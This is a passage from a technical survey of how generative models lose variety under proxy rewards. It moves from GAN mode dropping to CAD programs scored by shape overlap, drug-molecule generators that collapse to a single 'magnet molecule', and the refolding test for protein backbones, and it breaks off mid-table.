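If the generator draws only plain plates, a plain plate scores $0.9/(0.9+1)$, or 0.47, where 0.5 would mean a perfect match. A smear scores 0. The judge gives painted rims the maximum score, but the generator receives scores only for what it draws, so the difference between 0.47 and 0.5 is its only sign that something is missing. If painted rims made up 1% of the data, plain plates would score 0.497.

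GANs rarely use the original objective unchanged, because it often gives the generator too weak a signal to learn from. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) notes that a common replacement contains a reversed KL term, and links this term to generators that repeat "safe" samples instead of producing varied but "unsafe" ones. The direction of the KL divergence is a poor guide to coverage in reward training, but in imitation the data fix the target, so the direction affects coverage whenever the generator cannot match the data exactly.

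### Objects missing from generated scenes

Evidence from real images fits this account. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared the output of several GANs with their training photographs. They used a segmentation network to label each pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images with one of 336 object classes. They then measured each class's average area and how the areas varied together, and combined the differences between the two sets into a single number, the Fréchet segmentation distance.

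For bedrooms, this distance was 428.4 for a GAN called WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs differed by 5.57, so even StyleGAN's distance was well above sampling noise. WGAN-GP drew too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN matched the real photographs on all three but still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

Area alone cannot show whether a generator leaves people out or draws them too badly for the segmentation network to recognise. To find out, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest image to each that the later layers of Progressive GAN could produce. Those layers can produce any image that the whole generator can, so if they cannot reproduce a person, neither can the whole generator.

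The reconstructions of church scenes left out large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence, and the scenes looked as if the objects had never been there. A failed search could also have caused these omissions, but this is unlikely because the same method recovered the GAN's own images almost perfectly.

Rarity in the data does not fully explain which objects went missing. Bau and colleagues ask why a GAN would omit people when people are more common in the church photographs than fountains. They suggest that the generator omits classes that are too hard to draw, which would make this an example of favouring outputs that are easy to produce. However, their only measure of difficulty was the omissions themselves, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

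These GANs also learned from scratch, so they may never have been able to draw people. The study is evidence about what a generator can leave out under an adversarial objective, but it does not show a trained generator losing coverage it once had.

### Why a limited judge can accept a limited generator

Arjovsky and Bottou explain why a more powerful judge can stop the generator from learning. Realistic images occupy a thin slice of the space of all possible pixel values, and a generator's images occupy another. Unless the slices line up exactly, some judge can separate them perfectly while giving almost every image the same score as slightly altered versions of it, so the generator gets no indication of which small change would help. Working GANs therefore rely on imperfect judges. When Arjovsky and Bottou froze a GAN's generator and trained a new judge against it, the judge sometimes reached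 perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove that an imperfect judge can miss a lack of variety. In a simple version of their result, each judge $D$ gives every image a score between 0 and 1, and the distance between the data and the generator is the largest gap in average score that any available judge can find:

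$$d(P,Q)=\max_D\left|\mathbb{E}_{P}[D]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[D]\right|.$$

Suppose a generator produces only $m$ images, drawn at random from the data, and each judge has $p$ adjustable parameters. If $m$ is at least about $p/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms, then with high probability no judge measures a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ between the generator's output and the data.

The proof works by counting judges. For any one judge, the chance that the average score over $m$ random images differs from the true average by more than $\varepsilon$ falls exponentially as $m\varepsilon^2$ grows. The number of meaningfully different judges grows exponentially with $p$, so once $m\varepsilon^2$ is sufficiently larger than $p$, probably none of them has an error that large. Giving the judge more training data does not help, because the limit comes from how many different tests it can apply.

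The theorem shows that a judge can accept a generator with a limited set of images, but it does not show that training leads to such a generator or that hard-to-produce images disappear first. With a million parameters and a tolerance of 0.1, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 million images, which is few only in comparison with the number of possible images. The proof draws these images at random, which keeps common and rare classes in roughly their original proportions, so the set would still include people and painted rims. A follow-up, *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017), looked for limited variety in trained GANs by checking samples for duplicates.

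If a generator drops a class that makes up a share $\delta$ of the data and keeps everything else in proportion, no judge, however large, can find a gap in average scores between the data and the generator's outputs that is larger than $\delta$. When training stops with a gap of 0.05, a class that makes up 4% of the data could therefore be missing entirely. The generator is most likely to drop a class it draws badly, because the judge penalises its failed attempts.

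An unlimited judge would create a different problem by favouring generators that copy their training data. Arora and colleagues show that, for high-dimensional data, such a judge measures a large distance between a distribution and a finite random sample from it. A generator that matched the true distribution would therefore score poorly against the training images, while one that memorised them would score perfectly.

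Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) argue in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* that the set of possible judges should be large enough to identify the true distribution but small enough to prevent memorisation. They prove that even single-neuron networks can meet the first condition. This is compatible with the limited-judge theorem, because some judge can detect a difference between two distributions even if their average scores are almost the same.

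*Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) shows that judges designed for a particular family of generators can, in principle, reduce mode collapse. Because the judge must be matched to the generator, the result does not guarantee this for an arbitrary pair of networks. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also cautions that a small distance may mean that the generator is close to the data, or only that the judges are too weak to detect the difference.

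Arora and colleagues also tried a remedy, MIX+GAN, which trains up to five generators and five judges together. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using the Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety. The score rose from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single generator of about the same total size reached 7.34. Some members of the mixture tended to collapse and lose their share of the output, so training needed an extra term to keep the shares more even. The Inception score gives little information about which objects are missing from a scene.

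Diffusion models displaced GANs as the leading image generators in the early 2020s. They learn to remove noise that has been added to real images. Their usual objective is a squared error, but they avoid producing a single blurred average because they generate each image over many small steps. This objective is closely related to likelihood, and every training image contributes to it, so it should penalise leaving out a whole class of objects more than an adversarial judge would. Further training on preference scores weakens that protection, because those scores depend only on the images the model produces.

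## Computer-aided design programs scored by shape overlap

Engineers usually store a machine part as a list of construction steps, such as sketching an outline, stretching it into a solid, cutting a hole and rounding an edge. Anyone who needs a wider hole can then change one number and rebuild the part. Many parts exist only as drawings, scans or surface meshes, which lack those steps, so researchers train models to recover the steps. The model receives a picture, a mesh or a description and writes a program, often in CadQuery, a Python library for computer-aided design (CAD). A computer runs the program and compares the resulting solid with the target.

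This comparison provides a reward without any example programs, which is useful because almost all CAD datasets contain shapes without usable code (Joglekar, Regmi and colleagues, 2026, *Ortho2CAD*). But if a program crashes, there is no solid to compare.

### Overlap and distance

The most common score is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two solids share divided by the volume that they fill together:

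$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{vol}(A\cap B)}{\mathrm{vol}(A\cup B)}.$$

Identical solids score 1, and solids with no shared volume score 0.

The main alternative, Chamfer distance, compares surfaces. A program scatters points over both solids, giving sets $P$ and $Q$, and finds each point's nearest neighbour in the other set. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CAD-Coder*, use the squared form:

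$$\mathrm{CD}(P,Q)=\operatorname*{mean}_{p\in P}\,d(p,Q)^2+\operatorname*{mean}_{q\in Q}\,d(q,P)^2,$$

where $d(p,Q)$ is the distance from the point $p$ to its nearest neighbour in $Q$. A perfect match has a Chamfer distance of 0.

Both measures give little weight to small features. For example, if the target is a plate 100 mm square and 10 mm thick with four bolt holes 5 mm across, a plate without the holes could not be bolted to anything, but its overlap with the target is 0.992. If both plates are scaled to a width of 1, the Chamfer distance between them is about 0.00002. Guan and colleagues use a reward that is 1 for distances up to 0.00001 and then falls linearly to 0.01 at a distance of 0.5, so the plate without holes would receive a reward of 0.99998.

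The exact part still scores highest on both measures, so a generator that never failed would score at least slightly higher by drilling the holes. But drilling them adds code that might crash.

### When a plain block beats a detailed part

Suppose a model asked for a bracket can write a simple program for a plain block, which runs 98% of the time and overlaps the target by 0.70, or a program for a detailed bracket, which runs 60% of the time and overlaps it by 0.95. If failed runs earn nothing, the expected reward is 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.686 for the block and 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 for the bracket. Training therefore favours the block until the bracket program runs more than about 72% of the time (0.686/0.95).

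The designer of the reward can move that threshold.

| Reward for a program that runs | Reward for a failed run | Block's expected reward | Bracket's expected reward | Bracket wins above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0 | 0.686 | 0.570 | 72% |
| Overlap squared | 0 | 0.480 | 0.542 | 53% |
| Overlap to the fourth power | 0 | 0.235 | 0.489 | 29% |
| Overlap | −0.5 | 0.676 | 0.370 | 81% |
| Overlap | −1 | 0.666 | 0.170 | 85% |

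A steeper curve widens the gap between a rough match and a close one, so the detailed part is worth a higher risk of crashing. A penalty for crashing, a bonus for running and a flat curve all favour the block. Under the reward used by Guan and colleagues, a block at a Chamfer distance of 0.01 would earn 0.98 each time it ran, and a perfect bracket would have to run 96% of the time to beat it.

Steep reward curves in this field go back at least to *CSGNet* (Sharma, Goyal and colleagues, 2017), which trained a network to rebuild shapes by adding, subtracting and intersecting simple ones, such as circles and squares. The reward was $(1-x)^\gamma$, where $x$ is the Chamfer distance between outlines as a fraction of the image diagonal. With $\gamma=20$ on the paper's 64-pixel canvas, cutting the average error from two pixels to one raises the reward from 0.64 to 0.80. With $\gamma=1$, it would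 rise only from 0.978 to 0.989.

Invalid programs earned 0, and no program could exceed 13 instructions, enough for seven simple shapes and the six operations that join them. Sharma and colleagues wrote that $\gamma=20$ balanced program length well against visual likeness, but gave no figures. Their extended version, *Neural Shape Parsers for Constructive Solid Geometry* (2019), compared several values and found that steeper curves gave closer matches. It did not report how program length changed, so the claim about balance remains untested.

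A reward curve can also be too steep. If the reward were overlap to the twentieth power, the block would score 0.0008 when it ran. A model that could not yet build anything better would then get almost the same reward for the block as for a crash.

### How one crash hides the bolt holes

Failed runs also affect how much a model learns from the programs that work. Suppose GRPO draws eight attempts at the steel plate. Seven omit the holes and score 0.992, and one includes them and scores 1. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny here. The correct plate therefore gets a weight of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, which strongly pushes the model towards including the holes.

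If one of the seven plain-plate programs crashes instead, the standard deviation jumps, the correct plate's weight falls to +0.40 and each remaining plain plate's weight rises to +0.37. The update then mainly discourages crashes and reinforces plates with and without holes almost equally. The model is therefore more likely to learn small features once crashes are rare, provided that it still attempts them by then.

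Joglekar and colleagues use a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The holes therefore have little effect on the update even in a group with no crashes, because the correct plate's reward is only 0.007 above the average.

### Variety within one part and across many

Each prompt in this task has one target shape, so a block is wrong when the target is a bracket. The variety at risk is mostly across prompts. Given a thousand drawings, a model should produce threads, gear teeth, ribs and rounded edges wherever the drawings include them. If it returns a well-proportioned block for each drawing, the outputs still differ from one another, but whole classes of feature are missing. Repeated attempts at a single drawing would not reveal this loss, so evaluators have to compare the features across all the outputs with those across all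 the targets.

Variety can also disappear within a single prompt, because different programs can build the same solid. A program can make a tube by extruding a ring, rotating a rectangle around an axis or cutting a hole through a cylinder. All three results overlap the target perfectly, but some of the programs are easier to edit than others.

Niu, Yu and colleagues (2025) write in *From Intent to Execution* that models converge during training on "nearly identical responses" to a prompt. To counter this, they loosened the limit on how far each update can move the model. They report no measurement of the convergence and no run that isolates the effect of the looser limit, so the convergence is only their stated reason for the change.

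### Tests of overlap as the only reward

The best-known warning about simple shapes comes from *ConCAD* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which states that a reward based only on whether the code runs would drive a model towards trivial shapes such as a cube. The paper offers this as motivation and does not report a run with that reward.

Their own reward gives a program 0.1 for running, up to 1.0 for overlap, and up to 0.3 for code that matches features of a reference program, such as its hole patterns and proportions. The program keeps the last part even if it crashes. In the bracket example, if the detailed program matched 90% of those features and the block matched 20%, the threshold would fall from 72% to 55%.

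Zhai and colleagues tested the parts of this reward separately. After imitation training, the model had an overlap of 0.717. Further training that rewarded only overlap and whether the program ran lowered this to 0.700, while the full reward raised it to 0.734. A separate score for geometric relations, such as whether two cylinders share an axis, started at 0.903, fell to 0.897 with the partial reward and rose to 0.913 with the full one. These differences are small and have no error bars. They suggest that overlap was a weak training signal, but a model with an overlap of 0.700 is clearly not reducing every part to a cube. The code-level reward may also reduce variety among outputs for the same prompt, because a correct program that builds the part differently from the reference can score lower.

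Yin, Lu and colleagues (2025) report a larger effect in *RLCAD*. Their model rebuilds a part by stretching and spinning outlines taken from its faces. They observed that with overlap as the only reward, the model matched the rough volume and neglected fine detail. Adding reward terms for distance and surface direction raised overlap from 0.70 to 0.79. Since the exact part has the highest possible overlap, the first model had missed solutions that its own reward would have scored higher.

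The same ablation roughly measures variety across prompts by the share of target shapes that are the closest match to at least one output. If many outputs were similar blocks, they would all match the same few targets. This share rose from 57% to 72% with the fuller reward, though greater accuracy would also raise it, so the gain is not purely in variety. For each new part, Yin and colleagues restart the network that chooses the commands, so habits it learned on earlier parts cannot explain the lower figure. Each search seems to have settled on a coarse shape independently.

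The fuller reward did not solve the problem of small features. In one failure, a large sphere already earned more than 0.99, and the remaining details barely changed the score.

### Long programs and failed runs

Joglekar and colleagues state that overly long programs fail more often and so "censor the learning signal". They give this as a reason for choosing an update rule that does not favour length, but do not test this claim separately. Niu and colleagues leave programs that hit the length limit out of the reward calculation instead of scoring them 0. This removes one penalty on long programs, but no ablation isolates its effect.

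*Ortho2CAD* shows that programs can run reliably and still produce the wrong shape. After training that rewarded shape overlap and scored failures as 0, the model's programs ran 100% of the time on all four test sets of 100 drawings, but their average overlap on drawings with hand-placed dimensions was only 0.30. On the same drawings, programs from GPT-5.5, a general model with no special training, ran 93% of the time and averaged 0.68, with failures counted as 0.

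On a set of more complex parts, an imitation-trained model that had seen similar parts averaged a shape overlap of 0.62 despite failing 15% of the time, compared with 0.52 for the reward-trained model, which never failed. The two models had different training data, so the difference can't be attributed to the reward alone. Compared with its starting model, the reward-trained model had higher overlap on three of the four sets and slightly lower overlap on the fourth, at 0.78 instead of 0.79.

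Even when failed code scores zero, a model can move towards invalid code instead of safe programs. When Guan and colleagues used Chamfer distance as the only reward, the model began to write invalid code after about 200 steps, and training broke down. That run also lacked the reward for correct formatting, and that reward may be what keeps the code readable to the scoring program. Once every attempt in a group fails, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so it cannot move the model back towards valid code.

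### CADENA, with and without a KL penalty

The strongest evidence that overlap can work well as a reward comes from Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues (2026) in *CADENA*. Their model adds one operation at a time and receives an image of the difference between the target and what it has built so far. The reward is the overlap after each operation, or 0 if the program fails. They trained the model with and without a KL penalty and compared the results on three full test sets, one of which, MCB, consists of real mechanical parts.

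| Test set | Imitation only: overlap (failed) | Overlap reward: overlap (failed) | Overlap reward and KL penalty: overlap (failed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCAD | 0.92 (2.6%) | 0.96 (0.4%) | 0.96 (0.5%) |
| Fusion 360 | 0.89 (3.8%) | 0.94 (1.2%) | 0.94 (0.9%) |
| MCB | 0.75 (12.0%) | 0.88 (0.7%) | 0.88 (1.0%) |

The penalty seemed to help on samples of 1,000 parts, where it raised overlap on MCB from 0.914 to 0.934, but the advantage disappeared on the full sets, so Kabisov and colleagues left it out. They measured accuracy with one program per part, so their test cannot show whether the penalty preserves different ways of building the same part.

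In another experiment, each model tried 12 candidates for each operation and kept the best. On MCB this raised the imitation-trained model's overlap from 0.75 to 0.83, but the reward-trained model's only from 0.88 to 0.90. The smaller gain is consistent with the reward-trained model's attempts having become more alike, though it also had less room to improve. The reward-trained model still scored higher when both had more attempts, unlike in the typical case of diversity collapse.

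Reward training also improved the model on all six families of mechanical part in the benchmark, as judged by a score that compares surface directions as well as positions. This is evidence that the model was not falling back on simple blocks across the board. But when this stricter score was used as the reward, the score rose on a sample of MCB parts while overlap fell from 0.80 to 0.76.

Gears remained the weakest family. The model builds the body and something like teeth, but often gets the number of teeth wrong. Kabisov and colleagues explain that a gear with one tooth too few has almost the same error as one with the correct number.

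They also counted which operations the trained model chose. It began 80% of DeepCAD parts by stretching an outline and 73% of MCB parts by spinning one, which suits the many turned parts in MCB, so its first step clearly depends on the target. The choice narrows at the second step, where stretched outlines and holes make up almost 99% of operations on MCB, compared with 55% in the synthetic programs used for imitation training. All other operations, including rounded edges, bevels and swept tubes, make up just over 1%, and some of them change the volume very little. The figures cannot show whether the reward caused this narrowing, because the test parts may need these operations less often than the synthetic ones did, and there is no matching count for the model before reward training.

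## Drug-like molecules scored by predicted properties

A generator that designs drugs usually has a list of wanted properties rather than a target to copy, as a CAD model has. Many different molecules might have those properties. During training, a program predicts the properties from each molecule's structure, and the prediction serves as the proxy reward.

One common score is QED (quantitative estimate of drug-likeness), a number from 0 to 1 that combines ratings of several properties, such as molecular weight and the number of aromatic rings. Other scores come from models trained on laboratory measurements to predict how strongly a molecule acts on a particular protein.

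Some generators write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES, in which "CC" is ethane. Others choose reaction steps, starting from a chemical that suppliers keep in stock. They pick a reaction template (a rule for which groups of atoms react and what they form) and a second chemical to react with the first, so each product comes with a proposed way to make it.

To compare two molecules, chemists list the small structural fragments in each. Tanimoto similarity is the number of fragments that both molecules contain divided by the number found in either, the same ratio as the overlap score for solids. The diversity of a set is usually calculated as one minus the average similarity between its members.

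### One product for almost every input

*PGFS++* (Zhang, James and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that improve a given molecule in up to four reactions, using 102 templates and about 118,000 stock chemicals. An earlier system, PGFS, predicts a description of the second chemical it needs and takes the closest matches from the catalogue. Its successor, PGFS+, scores every compatible chemical directly, typically about 1,000 for each template. The reward is the gain in QED from input to product.

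The more powerful search raised QED and almost eliminated variety. PGFS+ turned 1,974 of 2,000 test molecules into the same product, and the test set yielded only 27 different products. In a larger test, 12,415 of 12,689 attempts ended at a single molecule. Zhang and colleagues call such a product a "magnet molecule".

PGFS+ had learned to choose similar templates and second chemicals regardless of the starting molecule. The reactions must have erased most of the differences between inputs, since so many led to identical products, and the average similarity between input and product was only 0.09. The reward did not discourage this, because the input's QED is fixed before the generator acts. Only the product's QED matters, so the same product can be the best choice for every input.

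A shared recipe was probably also easier to learn, because the generator can train on it in every attempt, but can train on a route suited to one starting molecule only when that molecule comes up. In the later PGFS++ runs on QED, which lasted about a million steps, each of the more than 100,000 starting molecules came up only about four times.

The magnet was also a poor result, so this case combines diversity collapse with reward hacking. Every reaction ran in the chemistry software, but a separate model that estimates whether reactions would work gave the PGFS+ recipes an average plausibility of 0.01 out of 1.

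### A bonus for resembling the input

PGFS++ changes the reward. If $s$ is the similarity between input and product, the generator earns

$$r=\Delta\mathrm{QED}\times(1+0.5\,s),$$

but no more than 0.1 when $s$ is below 0.25. Returning the input unchanged earns nothing, because the bonus multiplies a gain of zero.

| System | QED gain | Diversity | Distinct products from 2,000 inputs | Similarity to input |
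|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGFS+ | 0.261 | 0.023 | 27 | 0.09 |
| PGFS+ with a larger bonus for randomness | 0.215 | 0.843 | 1,975 | 0.31 |
| PGFS++ | 0.229 | 0.837 | 1,988 | 0.37 |

PGFS++ lost about an eighth of the QED gain but recovered nearly all the variety. The average plausibility of its recipes rose to 0.53.

The similarity bonus may not fully explain why PGFS++ avoided collapse. At the average values in the table, the bonus alone would give a magnet 0.273 and a typical PGFS++ product 0.271, so only the cap makes the magnet unattractive. Yet when Zhang and colleagues raised the cap to 0.3, high enough not to affect the average magnet, diversity stayed at 0.84. The entropy bonus also used in training, which rewards the generator for keeping its choices random, may explain this. The collapsed run's figures match those for an entropy coefficient of 0.01, while the settings listed for PGFS++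 use 0.05. At 0.05, PGFS+ did not collapse even without the similarity bonus (middle row of the table). At the same coefficient, adding the similarity bonus brought a slightly larger QED gain and products closer to their inputs.

If products are similar enough to their inputs on average, the generator cannot be turning every input into the same product. Tanimoto similarity behaves like the inner product of unit vectors, so if a set of inputs has an average pairwise similarity of $q$, no molecule can have an average similarity to them above $\sqrt{q}$. For the test molecules $q$ is about 0.10, which gives a limit of 0.32. PGFS++ averaged 0.37, so it must have made more than one product. The similarity threshold of 0.25 is below the limit, so meeting it would not be enough to rule out a single product. Zhang and colleagues derive a different bound, on the diversity lost, but they assume that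 the generator picks evenly among all products in the permitted range of similarity, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

Penalties for repetition worked less well. One penalty removed the reward for any high-QED molecule that had already appeared more than 25 times. Diversity rose to 0.888, but the average gain fell to 0.004, and at least half the test molecules showed no gain. Another lowered the reward for products resembling any of more than 6,000 known magnets. It kept a gain of 0.229, but diversity reached only 0.494.

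In *PairIT*, Lawrence, Vani and colleagues (2026) also reward similarity to the input, so that their generator, which edits SMILES text, is less able to exploit the model that predicts the properties. But they note that a generator tied closely to its input may do little more than copy it.

### Hard to generate and hard to make

A molecule that is easy for a generator to produce may be hard to make in a laboratory. A text-based generator can write an unstable molecule as easily as a stable one. Gao and Coley (2020), in *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, ran a synthesis-planning program on the output of leading generators and found many molecules that chemists could not readily make. A generator may also almost never propose a molecule that chemists could make cheaply, in one step, from two stock chemicals. The magnet recipe was easy for PGFS+ to produce, regardless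 of what a chemist would have thought of it.

Measures of how hard molecules are to make also give conflicting results. The synthetic accessibility score rates a molecule from its structure alone. On a task with an HIV protein, molecules from REINVENT4, a generator with no reaction rules, scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is easiest to make. Those from PGFS++ scored 0.62–0.64, although only PGFS++ supplied recipes for making its molecules. The estimated plausibility of those recipes ranged from 0.31 to 0.78 between training runs. Zhang and colleagues did not make any of the molecules in the laboratory.

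Requiring a synthesis recipe for each molecule can narrow the output, most plainly by excluding molecules that no sequence of permitted reactions can produce. On the HIV task, REINVENT4's molecules had a diversity of 0.77, compared with 0.71–0.75 for PGFS++ and 0.46 for SynFlowNet, both reaction-based generators. The three systems differ in many other ways, so the reaction rules may not explain the gaps.

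Penalising failed reactions can also lead a generator to do nothing. PGFS++ normally considers only second chemicals that fit the chosen template, and no reaction failed during its training. When Zhang and colleagues removed that filter, each failed reaction incurred a 1-point penalty. If a successful reaction gains about 0.23 points, it has to succeed about 81% of the time to score better on average than stopping at once. The generator learned to stop at once on every input. Its outputs were therefore the unchanged inputs, which gave it a diversity of 0.897, higher than that of PGFS++.

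Reaction rules do not make collapse inevitable, though. Sandhu, Sinha and Liu (2026), in *MIPS*, used a smaller set of 17 reaction types and 350 building blocks, with predicted binding to an enzyme as the reward. They trained a generator with GRPO and drew 50,000 samples. In each of three runs, essentially all the samples were copies of one molecule. RGFN, a method that aims to produce molecules in proportion to their reward, found about 34,700 distinct molecules with the same reactions.

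The molecule that GRPO collapsed to was not among the best. It scored 6.5 on average across the runs, while RGFN found 18 structurally distinct groups of molecules scoring above 7. But RGFN's average over all samples was only 4.2, so GRPO did far better on average score, which is what it maximises. GRPO also collapsed to a single output when Sandhu and colleagues trained it to build evolutionary trees, a task with no chemical reactions.

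*Molecular Design in Synthetically Accessible Chemical Space via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found a similar pattern. The reaction-based system REACTOR maintained high diversity, while MolDQN, which edits molecules without specifying how to synthesise them, tended to produce the same molecule repeatedly. Only 12% of MolDQN's outputs were unique, yet its average predicted activity was higher than REACTOR's.

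### The Fréchet ChemNet Distance

Someone who sees only average scores would rank these collapsed generators highly. A common way to look at the whole set is the Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD), introduced by Preuer, Renz and colleagues (2018), in *Fréchet ChemNet Distance*. ChemNet is a neural network that learned to predict the results of about 6,000 biological tests. Its second-to-last layer turns each molecule into a list of numbers. FCD takes the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of those numbers for the generated set, does the same for a set of real molecules ($m_w$, $C_w$), and computes

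$$d^2=\lVert m-m_w\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right).$$

If each molecule were described by a single number, this would be the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A generator that only ever makes one molecule has a standard deviation of zero, so the second term equals the variance of the real set.

Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD) detects severe collapse. Preuer and colleagues simulated collapse by drawing 5,000 real molecules from one cluster of similar structures, and the distance rose sharply. In a separate comparison, FCD was 0.2 for a random sample of real molecules, 1.6 for a generator that imitated real molecules and 58.8 for a simple program that strung carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms together at random. For generators trained to target one brain receptor, it ranged from 24 to 48. Those generators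 were supposed to specialise, so a large distance from molecules in general does not show that they had lost good candidates. FCD also depends on sample size.

### AddCarbon

A low distance can be just as misleading. *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) describes a deliberately useless generator called AddCarbon. It picks a molecule from the training data, inserts one carbon atom at a random place in its SMILES text, and returns the result if it is valid and not already in the data.

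They tested it on GuacaMol, a standard benchmark that converts FCD to a score of $\exp(-0.2\times\mathrm{FCD})$, where 1 is best. The distances below are calculated from the results listed in *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper.

| Generator | Novelty | FCD score | FCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of training molecules | 0.000 | 0.929 | 0.37 |
| LSTM, a neural network that writes SMILES | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.46 |
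| AddCarbon | 1.000 | 0.871 | 0.69 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.974 | 0.863 | 0.74 |

AddCarbon also scored 1.000 for validity and 0.999 for uniqueness. Among the generators that did more than copy, only the LSTM had a better FCD score.

Adding a carbon to a molecule usually changes the numbers ChemNet computes for it only slightly, so doing this to every molecule barely changes the mean and covariance of the set. FCD doesn't test for copying, and exact copies of the training molecules score best. The novelty measure was supposed to catch copies, but it detects only exact matches, so adding one atom is enough to pass. AddCarbon had no reward training and its output was as varied as the data, but it shows that a generator can satisfy a distance-based objective by making trivial changes to existing molecules.

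Renz and colleagues also tested generators that maximise predicted activity. They split the laboratory data for each protein in two, then trained the scoring model on one half and a control model on the other. During optimisation, the scoring model's score kept rising, while the control model's score sometimes stalled or fell. High-scoring molecules often contained reactive or rare chemical groups that would lead a chemist to reject them.

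### What benchmarks measure now

Papers still use the old measures, often with warnings. *SmileyLlama*, which describes a language model adapted to chemistry, reports GuacaMol's five scores and still defines novelty by exact match. *ReproBAIT* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, defines novelty the same way and cautions that neither novelty nor uniqueness demonstrates useful biological activity. *Higher-Order Molecular Grammars for Generative and Foundation Models in Chemistry* (2026) uses FCD as a main measure but interprets it alongside validity, novelty and structural comparisons.

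Other evaluations add measures that a one-atom edit is less likely to satisfy. *Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (2026) reports each product's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the training data, and the share of products with a new scaffold (the core of rings and links). Adding a carbon to a side chain does not change the scaffold. Some benchmarks also guard against scores that a generator can easily inflate. Penalised logP, a score based on how readily a molecule dissolves in oil, rises with molecular length, so *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026) separates methods that limit length from those that do not.

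*Diverse Hits in De Novo Molecule Design* (Renz, Luukkonen and Klambauer, 2024) counts distinct successes with a measure called #Circles, the size of the largest group of high-scoring molecules in which every pair differs by at least a set distance. A thousand near-copies of one molecule therefore count once. Average diversity doesn't reflect the number of distinct successes, so two very different molecules can score higher than a large, varied collection. #Circles compares the outputs only with one another, so lightly edited training molecules could still do well if the originals were varied and high-scoring.

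Renz, Luukkonen and Klambauer compared 12 generators, limiting each to either 10,000 scored molecules or ten minutes. The generators found anywhere from a handful to several thousand distinct successes. Nearly all ran with a filter that gave no reward to molecules close to earlier successes, much like the repetition penalty that failed in PGFS+. The filter may have worked better here because the benchmark counts every success found along the way, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested only the final generator. Here too, variety involved a trade-off, as some generators reached high counts by producing larger and less drug-like molecules.

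## Protein structures scored by how well they refold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it can do. Designers can write the amino-acid sequence directly, or they can generate a shape first, then look for a sequence to fit it, as Wanasekara, Wagle and colleagues (2026) describe in the review *Generative machine learning for protein design*. In the second approach, the generator produces a backbone, the path of the chain through space without the side groups that distinguish one amino acid from another. Some backbones look plausible, but no sequence would fold into them. Researchers use a computed refolding score as a proxy for laboratory tests.

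### The refolding test

*Generating Highly Designable Proteins with Geometric Algebra Flow Matching* (2024) sets out the usual procedure. ProteinMPNN, a neural network, reads the backbone and proposes eight amino-acid sequences for it. Another network, ESMFold, predicts from each sequence alone how it would fold. A program then lays each prediction over the original backbone and computes the root-mean-square deviation,

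$$\mathrm{RMSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i-y_i\rVert^2},$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the positions of the $i$th residue (one amino acid in the chain) in the two structures. The smallest of the eight values is the self-consistency RMSD, or scRMSD. The backbone passes if this is below 2 Å. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues are about 3.8 Å apart. A generator's designability is the share of its backbones that pass.

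Keeping the best of eight sequences makes the test easier to pass. If each sequence had an independent one-in-four chance of refolding correctly, the backbone would pass 90% of the time.

A pass means ESMFold predicts that a sequence designed by ProteinMPNN will fold into the generated backbone, which is weaker than showing that the protein would fold in a test tube. A failure is ambiguous too, because ProteinMPNN may not have found a suitable sequence, or ESMFold may have mispredicted the structure of one. Even natural backbones cause some failures. *ProteinZero* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of the sequences ProteinMPNN designed for natural structures of up to 150 residues refolded to within 2 Å.

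### Helices, sheets and loops

Protein chains contain three main kinds of local structure. In an alpha helix, the chain winds into a coil, and each residue bonds to the one four places further along. In a beta sheet, stretches of chain called strands lie side by side, each bonded to its neighbours. Loops are the irregular stretches in between.

Helices are probably easier to generate because their bonds are local. A generator can extend a helix by repeating one short pattern. Two neighbouring strands in a sheet may be dozens of residues apart along the chain, yet they must line up at the right distance and angle. A sheet is therefore harder to produce, because more of its parts must fit together. ProteinMPNN and ESMFold may also be less accurate on sheets, in which case a sound sheet would score worse than an equally sound helix. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments described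 here do not test it directly.

### How large the surplus is

*Generating Highly Designable Proteins with Geometric Algebra Flow Matching* compared six generators, including its own (GAFL), with natural structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB). Each generator produced 200 backbones at each of five lengths from 100 to 300 residues. The loop column below is what remains after subtracting helices and sheets.

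| Source | Designability | Helix | Sheet | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proteins | – | 39% | 23% | 38% |
| FrameDiff | 54% | 53% | 20% | 27% |
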